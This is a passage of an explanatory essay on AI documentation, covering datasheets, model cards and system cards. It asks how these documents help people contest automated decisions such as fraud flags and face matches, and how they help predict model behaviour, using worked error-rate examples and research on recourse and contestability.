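# Documentation for contestability and documentation for prediction of AI behavior

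## What AI documentation is and the two purposes it is asked to serve

AI documentation is the written record that developers publish about the datasets, models and products they build. It has three main forms. A datasheet is a structured record of a dataset that explains why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and how others should use it. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports its intended uses, its test results by group and condition, and its known limits. A system card is a longer report that a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) publishes with a model. It covers what the model can do, the safety tests the company ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for releasing the model.

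Two bodies of research study these documents. One, on accountability, treats documentation as a way for outsiders to question those who build and use AI. The other, on safety, treats it as evidence about what a model will do, especially in severe or untested situations. The two purposes can require very different documentation, even for a single ordinary system.

### A fraud tool and two of its readers

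Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores each claim for signs of fraud and stops payment on high-scoring claims until an investigator reviews them. Suppose also that the software caught 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones when the vendor ran it on past claims, and that the agency handles 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent. At those rates, the software flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the claims it flags are honest.

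One of those people wants her money, and she first has to learn that software played a part in the decision. Then she needs to know which of her records it used, whether they are correct, what the vendor designed the score to do, and which official can overturn the result. The error rates also help her, because an agency that treats a flag as proof of fraud will be wrong most of the time, and her adviser can say so at a hearing. But the 85% describes flagged people in general, so it doesn't clear her. Only the record of her own case can show that, for example, a landlord's late paperwork made her address look false.

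The official who must decide whether to extend the software to the whole country needs an estimate of how often it will hold up honest claims in conditions where nobody has yet run it, and some indication of how far off that estimate might be. The 5% rate comes from past claims, perhaps from one region, under rules that may since have changed. If the rate rose to 8% elsewhere, then for every 100,000 claims the software would hold up 7,920 honest ones instead of 4,950. The claimant's file and the address for her appeal are nearly useless for making this estimate.

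### From datasheets to system cards

The datasheet came first. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated in 2018, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposed that the creators of a dataset answer a list of questions about it, after reading them all before collecting any data. The questions cover, in order, why the creators made the dataset and who funded it, what it contains, how they gathered and labeled the data, and the dataset's uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues argued against automating the process because they wanted the creators to stop and think about what they were doing.

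Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets mainly for people choosing a dataset for a task. They add that policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is in the dataset may also find a datasheet valuable. For the fraud software, a datasheet might state that every training claim came from one city, or that the vendor counted a claim as fraudulent once an investigator suspected it, without a court finding. A reader would have only the vendor's word for this because, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, a datasheet does not prove what is in a dataset.

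*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach from data to trained models. Timnit Gebru was an author of both proposals. Whoever released a model would write a card of one or two pages, intended for engineers, rival developers, policymakers, organizations thinking of adopting the technology and, last on the list, "impacted individuals". Mitchell and colleagues did not ask developers to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

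"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. A list of intended uses is short for models like these, but it has no natural end for a model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions. Developers of these more general models also had to worry about what people might do with them, and what the models might do when working unattended. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a "system card" with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and system cards have since become very long.

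Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a system card published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was 319 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a contents list that runs to page 210. Its tests cover seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, cyberattack, responses to harmful requests, the safety of agents that act on a computer, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. The page counts give a fair idea of the priorities. Alignment takes up 49 pages, while the part on bias and integrity, which is the most similar to the 2018 model card, takes up seven, including some on elections.

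OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, is a web page with a change log. Its overview starts with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, then covers the model's resistance to manipulation, its alignment and the monitoring of its behavior. Over the four weeks after publication, OpenAI added appendices on other products, revised its account of what the alignment tests could establish, and corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had set up wrongly. Anthropic also revises its system cards after publication. Two days after issuing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it corrected figures that carried the wrong product's name. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its published account therefore has to keep track of which version they read.

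Google still uses the older name, "model card." Google DeepMind's index *Model cards*, which includes its Gemini 4 Argon model, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. Some cards rely on earlier ones. For example, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and for more on known limitations. The two names are sometimes used interchangeably. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, uses both "model card" and "system card" for the same 200-page document.

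Specialists read 200-page system cards, and for other readers Anthropic (2026) publishes plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub website. Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula regard system cards as an important means of public accountability, but their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some of those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, and others on very large computing budgets. The researchers found similar practices across the industry. On these results, a specialist is not much better placed than the reader of a datasheet, who also has to take the writer's word.

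### What a test result describes

Model cards and system cards consist largely of evaluation results. An evaluation is a test made up of a set of inputs, a way of running the system on them, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For instance, to check whether Claude treats political views fairly, Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality.

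Anthropic ran this test on Claude Sonnet 5 in two settings. The model scored 86.2% through the interface that software developers use, with no added instructions. It scored 95.7% on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where standing instructions tell Claude to engage even-handedly.

The trained model is the set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The deployed system that people use combines the weights with the instructions, filters and other software around them, and often the staff who act on the output. In the benefits agency, an administrator who lowers the score at which payment stops will flag more honest people without changing the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's product page for the successor, *Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that when a filter flags a question about biology, an older model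 called Opus 5 answers it in most Claude applications. In those cases, a test of Fable 5.2's weights alone would describe a model that did not answer the question.

Developers test the model alone or the finished product, depending on what they want to know. OpenAI ran its main tests of responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model behaves acceptably on its own. This is a sensible precaution because filters can fail. But the results cover only one component of the finished product, which leaves a gap for anyone asking about an incident involving that product. Anthropic states in each part of the card which configuration it tested.

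Gebru and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to perform well if the conditions of use do not match the data that developers trained or tested it on. They cite a study of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men and wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Their average accuracy on a set of mostly light-skinned faces would have looked high. To address this, Mitchell and colleagues propose disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results by group or condition instead of as one average.

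Test results can make a model look worse or better than it is. OpenAI built its harmful-request tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. A reader who took them for everyday failure rates would think the model worse than it is. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI also added that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed could run a political manipulation campaign, and classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Researchers use the term predictive validity for how well a test result forecasts what happens outside the test. It is harder to predict novel behavior, meaning behavior in a kind of situation that the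 documented tests did not cover.

### Contestability and prediction

Contestability is the ability of affected people, or others acting for them, to challenge an automated decision as wrong and have it reviewed. Documentation written for this purpose concerns something that has already happened, such as an agency stopping a payment or a journalist finding that a product doesn't work. The challenger asks for grounds, such as the data behind the decision or evidence that the agency used the software for something its vendor advised against. The challenger also asks for a remedy, which may be a corrected record, back payment or the withdrawal of the system. The documentation can serve its purpose even when the challenge fails, because a claimant whose file shows that she did conceal an income has still had a proper answer.

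Documentation serves prediction by stating what a system will do under given conditions, precisely enough that later events could prove the statement wrong. "The software is reliable" is too vague for this purpose. A more useful statement would be "In its first year in the northern region, the software will flag no more than 6% of honest claims," which anyone with the figures can check at the end of the year.

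Frontier developers often give readers only part of what they need to check a conclusion. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached a threshold it calls CB-2, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts who might develop new biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on the system card, agreed but asked what higher test result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. The complaint is fair, because readers who don't know which score would have changed the conclusion cannot check it, even if they can check the scores.

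Both purposes are already present in the model card proposal. Mitchell and colleagues write that affected people might use a card "to pursue remedies". A few lines later, they recommend breaking results down by group so that readers can begin to gauge how fair a system's future outcomes will be. The same results can serve both purposes. If the fraud software wrongly flags 12% of honest claimants with foreign-born parents and 4% of other honest claimants, a claimant has grounds for a complaint and the official has a reason to expect trouble in a city with many immigrants.

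Still, the overlap covers only part of what each reader wants. The main question is whether they would want different documents even if they agreed on every fact about a system. Suppose the claimant's adviser and the official agreed on everything known about the software, including its error rates in each region tested, the origin of its training data, and the faults the vendor has found. Their demands might then converge. In that case they had disagreed about facts, perhaps about how often such systems fail at their ordinary work or how well past tests forecast later behavior, and better evidence could settle the dispute. Or the adviser might still ask for her client's file and a named person who can reverse the decision, while the official still asked for a forecast with a margin of error. Further tests of the software would not resolve that difference. One document that held everything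 might satisfy them both until somebody had to decide which tests to pay for and what to put on the first page.

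## How a model card exposes a system that fails

To show that a benefits agency's fraud software doesn't work, a claimant's adviser needs to know what the vendor promised and how often the software is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues complained that, before model cards, systematic errors emerged only after a model was in use and the people it had failed reported them. They mention Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who discovered that commercial face recognition software could not detect her own face. She and others later measured how badly such software did on darker-skinned women. With a model card, someone in her position could start from published figures.

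### The nine parts of a model card

A card opens with **model details**: the developer, the version and date, the type of model, the license and an address for questions. An outsider needs this information first, because an error rate for version 5 is weak evidence about a decision made using version 1. Mitchell and colleagues also expected readers to check the developer's identity for possible conflicts of interest.

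**Intended use** covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. This section is probably the easiest part of the card to use against whoever deploys the model. If the vendor's card advises against stopping a payment before an investigator has looked at the claim, and the agency does so anyway, nobody needs to test the model to show that the agency ignored the advice.

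Under **factors**, the developer lists whatever is likely to change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took a picture or the light in the room. The developer then lists the factors it tested and explains any difference between the two lists. If the developer calls a group relevant but did not test the model on it, that omission is fair grounds for a complaint.

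**Metrics** are the measures of error, and a lot depends on which ones the developer prints. The fraud software described earlier, with 1,000 fraudulent claims among 100,000, has four different error rates at once:

- its false positive rate, the share of honest claims that it flags, is 5%;
- its false negative rate, the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, is 10%;
- its false discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that are honest, is about 85%;
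- its false omission rate, the share of unflagged claims that are fraudulent, is about 0.1%.

A vendor free to choose would advertise the 0.1%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend printing all four error rates and explaining which one the developer worked hardest to reduce. They point out that the operators of a surveillance system want it to miss nobody, while the people under surveillance don't want to be wrongly identified. The developer should also give the decision threshold, the score at which the software raises a flag, and ideally a slider that shows how the error rates change as the threshold moves.

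The evaluation data and training data sections describe the data the developer used to test and train the model. An outsider can check whether the people in the test data resemble the people the system now judges. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the test data to include public datasets so that others could repeat the test. They asked for much less information about the training data, and would accept the share of each group and any other details that might indicate bias.

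**Quantitative analyses** gives the results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with margins of error. **Ethical considerations** covers sensitive data, effects on health or safety, and the harms the developer foresaw and what it did about them. The developer should say so if it considered a harm but could not estimate it. The last section, **caveats and recommendations**, covers remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data. An outsider can't do much to verify these last two sections, but a blank entry is worth asking about.

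### What a datasheet adds

Many failures start in the data, which a model card only outlines. The questions Gebru and colleagues wrote for datasheets fall into seven groups.

| Questions about | What the creators describe | What an outsider can check or challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The purpose of the dataset, who made it and who paid | Whether the vendor borrowed data made for a different task, and whether the funder had a stake |
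| Composition | What each record contains, how representative the sample is, known errors and gaps, subpopulations | Whether people like the claimant are in the data at all |
| Collection | Sources, dates, sampling, the collectors' pay, notice and consent, ethical review | Whether the people in the data agreed to this, and whether anyone verified information that the creators inferred |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | What the creators changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | Whether the cleaning removed the kind of case now in dispute |
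| Uses | Earlier uses, tasks to avoid, features that could lead to unfair treatment | Whether the vendor went against a written warning |
| Distribution | Who can have the data, and under what license or legal restrictions | Whether a critic can lawfully get a copy and test it |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the data, corrections, updates, limits on keeping it | Whom to write to, and whether a known error is still there |

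Gebru and colleagues tested draft datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies and revised them as a result. They reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread these across the stages of making a dataset. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. An outsider therefore gets no signed statement of compliance to hold the company to, but may get enough facts for their own lawyer to judge whether it complied. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk, which gives the creators a reason to answer vaguely.

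Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues later recommended five documents over the life of a dataset, from a statement of requirements to a maintenance plan, in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021). They list a "data contester" among the people with a role in the maintenance plan, along with the maintainer and whoever files bug reports. They call this kind of visible engineering practice necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

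### When the average looks fine

Suppose a vendor tests a fraud flag on 10,000 honest claimants, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The system wrongly flags 2% of group A (180 people) and 12% of group B (120 people), for a total of 300 people, or 3%. Group B makes up a tenth of the honest claimants but two-fifths of those wrongly flagged. The vendor can truthfully advertise that 97% of honest claimants are not flagged, and readers can't tell from that figure that the error rate for group B is 12%.

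Disaggregated evaluation means reporting the 2% and the 12% separately. Each group must be large enough for its rate to be reliable. With 1,000 people in group B, the true rate probably lies between 10% and 14%. If the vendor had tested only 50 people and flagged six, the rate would still be 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 24%, and the vendor could dismiss the result as noise. This is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for margins of error.

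"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asks for results on combinations of groups, and gives a legal example. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and other plaintiffs lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the factory workers were all men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. A vendor that reported results for women and for group B, but not for women in group B, could miss the same sort of problem.

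The smile detector in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a less serious case. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They meant it for tasks such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or describing photographs to blind people, and the card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use. At a threshold of 0.5, all four error rates are between 0.04 and 0.14. When the results are broken down by age and gender, the false discovery rate is much higher for older men, meaning that more of the smiles the software reported on them were wrong. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from an album, but might not suit a diverse audience.

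If a shop used this detector to score its staff on friendliness, an older male employee could use the card alone to object that the developers had ruled out reading emotions and that the errors were worse for men his age. The card would give a dark-skinned employee much less to use. It lists race and skin type among the factors that probably matter, but gives no results for them because CelebA has no such labels. Developers can only break results down by attributes that somebody recorded, and Gebru and colleagues note that privacy is one reason such records may not exist.

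The paper's other example is TOXICITY, a model behind the Perspective tool, which scores online comments for rudeness. The test swaps different identity terms into template sentences. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already found. The Perspective team later changed the model, and version 5 performed more evenly across the terms. Someone whose comment was removed under version 1 can use the two sets of results to show that the fault existed and that the developer was able to reduce it.

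The measure in the TOXICITY card, pinned AUC, is less helpful to that person. It describes how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones for a given identity term when they are mixed with comments about other groups. Because it doesn't depend on a threshold, it can't show how many harmless comments about gay people a particular website would have blocked. That requires the false positive rate at the website's own threshold. According to the card, the synthetic sentences also cover only a small set of very specific comments.

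### Systems that do not work at all

Both of these models more or less work, and the question is for whom they work less well. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many deployed systems do not work well enough for that question to arise. (Inioluwa Deborah Raji also co-wrote the model card proposal.) They criticize what they call the functionality assumption, the usually unspoken belief that an AI product does what its makers claim it does. They expected to find this belief in marketing, but were surprised by how often critics of AI shared it.

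Auditors of hiring software, for example, mainly check for compliance with the "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. They rarely check whether the software picks good employees, so a program that chose applicants at random would probably pass.

Raji and colleagues drew their evidence from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalists and others. From more than 800 cases they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was presented as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. They then tagged and regrouped the cases until they had a stable set of categories. All the cases predate ChatGPT, and because they were chosen for being failures, they can't be used to estimate what share of deployed systems fail. They do show that such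 failures are not freak events and that they happen for many different reasons. Raji and colleagues sort the failures into four classes.

*Impossible tasks* are jobs that no system could do, however well engineered. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from a person's face, though there is no plausible link between the two. Predicting where crimes will happen fails for the more practical reason that no accurate record exists of when and where crimes occur. Police data depends on which victims come forward and where officers patrol. An error rate on a model card doesn't help here, because the developer would compute it from the same faulty records. The datasheet questions on collection and labeling are more likely to expose the problem.

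*Engineering failures* arise in design, in construction or from a missing safety feature. Raji and colleagues include in this class an Idaho benefits formula, a British effort to detect cheating in English exams, and a sepsis prediction program used by hundreds of hospitals. Outside researchers found the sepsis program poorly calibrated when they tested it in other hospital settings. A disaggregated evaluation would reveal that poor calibration, provided the developer tested at more than one hospital, but it would miss the fault in a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide alarm recalled in 2014. Users could turn the alarm off by waving a hand, and the company found in testing that they could also do so by accident. The sensor was bound to make some mistakes, and the danger came from having nothing in the product to prevent an accidental shutoff. The card for a trained model need not cover the product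 around it.

*Post-deployment failures* appear once a system meets conditions its makers did not prepare for. A language model behind Google's search engine, asked what to do during a seizure, returned advice on what not to do. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face searches in one year. A model card that listed image quality as a factor and gave results for poor images would have helped someone object.

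*Communication failures* are false or exaggerated claims. ScaleFactor, a startup, told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. Readers can look for such failures by checking whether the model card contradicts the sales material.

Raji and colleagues admit that they have no exact definition of "functional". It can't mean fit for the intended use, because some intended uses are impossible, or living up to the vendor's claims, because a vendor can set too low a standard. So it isn't always clear whether a system is broken or works but is unfair, and the fraud flag that wrongly flags 12% of group B could count as either. An adviser might do better to argue that the flag doesn't work on these claimants, because, as Raji and colleagues observe, claims about performance are often easier to measure than other complaints,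 and harder to deny.

They also accept that nobody can build a model that handles every rare situation. But the failures they describe involve basic functionality, without which a company should never have shipped the product, and "are not about unforeseeable corner cases in models". When New York's transit authority piloted facial recognition, the reported error rate was 100%, and the program went ahead anyway. Objecting to that requires only the published result of an ordinary test, not a theory of how the system might behave in strange circumstances.

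It is not entirely clear which uses a product must handle, because Raji and colleagues also expect it to withstand uses that the maker did not plan for but could have foreseen, such as a detective uploading a blurred photograph. Even so, a competent team could list most of those uses in an afternoon, so documentation can be short and still help a great deal to expose a system that fails.

### A threshold in the manual

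A warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. Amazon's Rekognition compares faces and gives each pair a similarity score out of 100. Customers can set a threshold below which the software returns no match, and in 2018 the default was 80. That July the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, used the default to compare every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. According to Amazon's account, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. The ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up 20% of Congress.

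Amazon replied that the test had used the wrong threshold. It told a reporter that it guided police to use 95 or higher, and on the same day published a blog post recommending 99. The ACLU of Northern California answered that the software never prompted users to state their purpose, and that Amazon's website showed a threshold of 80 for verifying people by their faces. Raji and colleagues treat the episode as a communication failure. They write that the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the default.

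The only police client that Amazon had acknowledged, a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. It treated the results as leads for investigators, who could not take enforcement action on a possible match alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have excluded. Amazon had given the investigators documentation but no direct training, and an analyst in a neighboring county called that documentation "very lacking or wrong". *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, adds that Amazon had helped design the Oregon system, which returned the five closest faces however low their scores. When this became public, an Amazon executive defended it.

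So the vendor recommended one thing in public and helped a customer do another, which means at least one client had not simply overlooked the documentation. A better-placed warning might have reached the police officers who didn't know about the setting, but it would not have fixed this inconsistency. The published figure of 99 did help the critics, because Gizmodo and POGO needed it to show that actual practice fell short.

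Amazon suspended police use of the software in June 2020 and extended the suspension indefinitely the following year (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Police elsewhere have continued to misunderstand what a match means. In November 2026, British police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that face-search results were intelligence and not evidence (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes Florida officers who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest.

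### Who checks the card

Amazon's cloud division published its first "service cards" in November 2022, including one for Rekognition's face matching (AWS, 2022). The card for the October 2024 release describes the suspension of police use in the section on intended uses, where a reader would look for it. It also gives results from iBeta, an accredited laboratory that tested the software at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit photographs. Of six groups defined by skin tone and gender, the group with the worst result still had 99.99988% of pairs showing different people correctly rejected.

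That figure means 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. Comparing 535 politicians with 25,000 photographs takes more than 13 million comparisons. If the worst group's rate applied to everyone, a search on that scale would produce about 16 false matches, even with good pictures. The card includes a warning that larger collections of faces carry more risk, but it doesn't include this calculation.

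Hiring a laboratory partly addresses the main weakness that Mitchell and colleagues saw in their proposal. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore wanted other checks alongside cards, including third-party audits, adversarial testing by technical and non-technical testers, and better ways for users to report problems.

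The ACLU's test was an audit of this kind. It used public photographs and the default settings, an independent expert verified it, and it needed nobody's permission. Audits that a company runs on itself are a weaker check because, as Raji and colleagues point out, the results are rarely made public. Model cards and outside audits work best together, since auditors need the card to know which claim to test, and without their results the public can't know whether to believe it.

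Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that cards would be useful before anything went wrong. They wrote that people considering a model had no way to understand its systematic effects before deploying it. One of their suggestions was to test on harder cases than the developer expects. For a model meant for a workplace with similar staff, they proposed one test set that matches the staff and another that includes children, elderly people and others from outside the workplace.

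A model card supports a limited kind of prediction. The developer tests the model in a situation that might well arise and publishes the result, and the buyer assumes the model will do about as well when that situation comes up. For a model that does one narrow job, such as a fraud score or a smile detector, that may be most of what a buyer needs to know. But it depends on somebody having thought of the situation beforehand, and Gebru and colleagues concede that the creators of a dataset cannot generally anticipate every use of it.

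## How documentation helps a person contest a decision

When a benefits agency stops a claimant's payments, published documents can help her find arguments, but they help her much less in getting a hearing or a remedy.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) assembles the steps of a challenge from 65 submissions, mostly from academics and private companies, to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. A person must first know that there was a decision and that she can challenge it. She needs some explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. She then needs a way to reach a reviewer. The review leads to a new decision, which she may be able to challenge in turn.

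### From notice to correction

Only the agency can tell the claimant that software flagged her, because she doesn't know there is a vendor whose website has a model card. Agencies often don't tell claimants this. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, on US states that used algorithms without telling people about a decision, adequately explaining it or telling them how to appeal.

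Documents are most useful for the next step, finding grounds. In the earlier example, the software wrongly flagged 120 of the 1,000 honest claimants in group B. If the group also contains 20 fraudulent claimants and the software flags 18 of them, then 120 of the group's 138 flags are false, or 87%. Any flagged claimant in group B can cite that figure to demand a review. Like the 85% for all flagged claimants, it doesn't clear her, because the 18 people who did commit fraud can cite it too. She still needs her own file to show that her flag is false.

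She then needs somewhere to take her argument. A document can tell her where to appeal, but only if an appeals process exists. The Australian submissions were divided between internal review by the body that made the decision, which can reverse it quickly, and external review by a regulator, ombudsman or court, which is more independent but often slow and expensive. None described in detail how a person would get from the decision to the review. Lyons and colleagues also mention Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. Of the 230 who had appealed a platform's decision, many had trouble with the process, often because the platform gave no instructions.

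A hearing achieves little if the reviewer defers to the software or lacks the authority to overrule it. The agency's rules can show whether the reviewer has that authority. Its records can give some idea of how much reviewers defer, if the agency counts how often they reverse a flag. If reviewers looked at all 138 flags in group B and reversed only five, the error rates on the model card would suggest that the reviews were not working.

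Finally, the agency has to restart the payments and pay what it owes. It also has to correct the faulty record, or the software may flag her again next month. A log of corrections lets her adviser check that the agency has done all this. The adviser may also learn from the log that the same fault affected other people, who don't know they have anything to contest.

### Contesting a decision or adapting to it

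Much of the technical research on helping people with unfavorable decisions is about something else. It concerns recourse, meaning what a person can change to get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the present decision is correct. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, separate this from what they call appeal, which corrects a decision based on faulty or incomplete data. (They use "recourse" for both, and call the first kind "recourse narrowly conceived".)

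One example is a university that admits students by a formula combining a test score and a grade average. A student with a score of 1200 and an average of 3.0 is rejected, and could get in by raising the score to 1500 or the average to 3.6. Telling her this is useful if 1200 is her real score, but insulting if she scored 1500 and a clerk typed 1200, because she would be studying for a score she already has.

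Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore suggest a letter that covers both situations. It would list the changes that would have produced a favorable outcome. It would also include a contact in case the person believes her profile should already reflect those changes, and a deadline for making them if not. They also want relatives and friends to be able to act for someone, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer has refused to pay.

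Advice about recourse is partly a forecast, so it is reliable only if the decision rule stays the same. A student may spend a year improving her grades only to find that the university has raised its threshold. Contesting a decision doesn't depend on future rules, since the facts are in the past. Recourse also makes little sense for an honest person flagged for fraud, who has no fraud to stop and could only try to avoid being flagged again.

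### What should overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to put contestability on the same formal footing as recourse. They ask what evidence should persuade decision makers to reverse a decision by their own standards. Applied to the fraud software, their scheme compares three decisions about the same claimant:

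- The *normatively correct* decision flags her only if she is in fact committing fraud. "Normative" refers here to the agency's own principle, whether or not the principle is a good one.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is the best available from a fixed set of facts about her, *x*, such as her income and rent. It flags her if *p(x)*, the true probability of fraud given those facts, is above a threshold *τ* that the agency has chosen.
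- The *actual* decision flags her if *p̂(x̃)* is above *τ*. Here *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability, and *x̃* is what the agency's records say about her, which may differ from the truth.

The decision can therefore be wrong because the model's estimate is inaccurate, the records are wrong, or the chosen facts leave out something important about her.

Many researchers expected explainable AI, techniques that show what drives a model's output, to expose such errors. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard techniques can't show that a particular decision was wrong. They trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and found that it rejected a person who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan safer, so at least one of these decisions is wrong. But perhaps the model should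 have rejected both requests, in which case the rejection stands. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular techniques, LIME, which estimates how much each fact raises or lowers the score, and Anchors, which finds conditions that almost guarantee a given output. Even when a person is right that a result is absurd, these techniques show only that there is an error near her case.

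The loan model is deliberately bad. It was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate. The example shows that such an oddity can occur, but it doesn't show how often banks' models produce one. The logical point also holds for good models.

In place of these explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence. The most technical is **predictive multiplicity**. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the vendor trains 100 such models, and 70 flag the claimant while 30 don't. If flagging her is the epistemically correct decision, 30 models are wrong, and otherwise 70 are. A model drawn at random from this process therefore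 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

The proof assumes that her records are accurate and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. Even then, the flag may be correct, in which case the agency's model was one of the 70 that got it right. The 30% shows that luck played a part in the decision, which is a good reason for a person to review her case but not enough on its own to clear her. If all 100 models had flagged her, the flag could still be wrong, since models trained on the same bad data can all make the same mistake.

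**Incorrect feature values** are simpler and probably more useful. If the landlord's late paperwork made the claimant appear to have no lease, she can supply the right date and ask what the software would have done. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the corrected record brings her score below the threshold, the agency can't defend the flag without casting doubt on its own model.

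**Overruling evidence** is information that the software did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that a belief should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that giving an ideal model more facts never increases the number of wrong decisions it makes on average. Real software usually has no place to enter the student's drafts, so she has to persuade a human reviewer that they matter. With a list of the model's inputs, she could at least see what information it left out.

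A standard model card contains none of this evidence because all of it concerns one person, so the organization would have to supply it with the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training many models, opening them to questions and reading extra submissions would cost money and might expose trade secrets. But they argue that without such evidence the right to contest may be meaningless, and that an organization unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

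The proposal works best when both parties want the right answer, as a bank does when it has turned away someone who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence, or mediate, when the parties' interests conflict. They also set aside objections to the decision maker's principles, though the claimants in group B may well want to argue that no agency should stop payments to 120 honest people to catch 18 fraudulent ones. Those numbers come from the kind of group results that a model card reports, and can't be found in a single person's file.

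### The right to contest in European law

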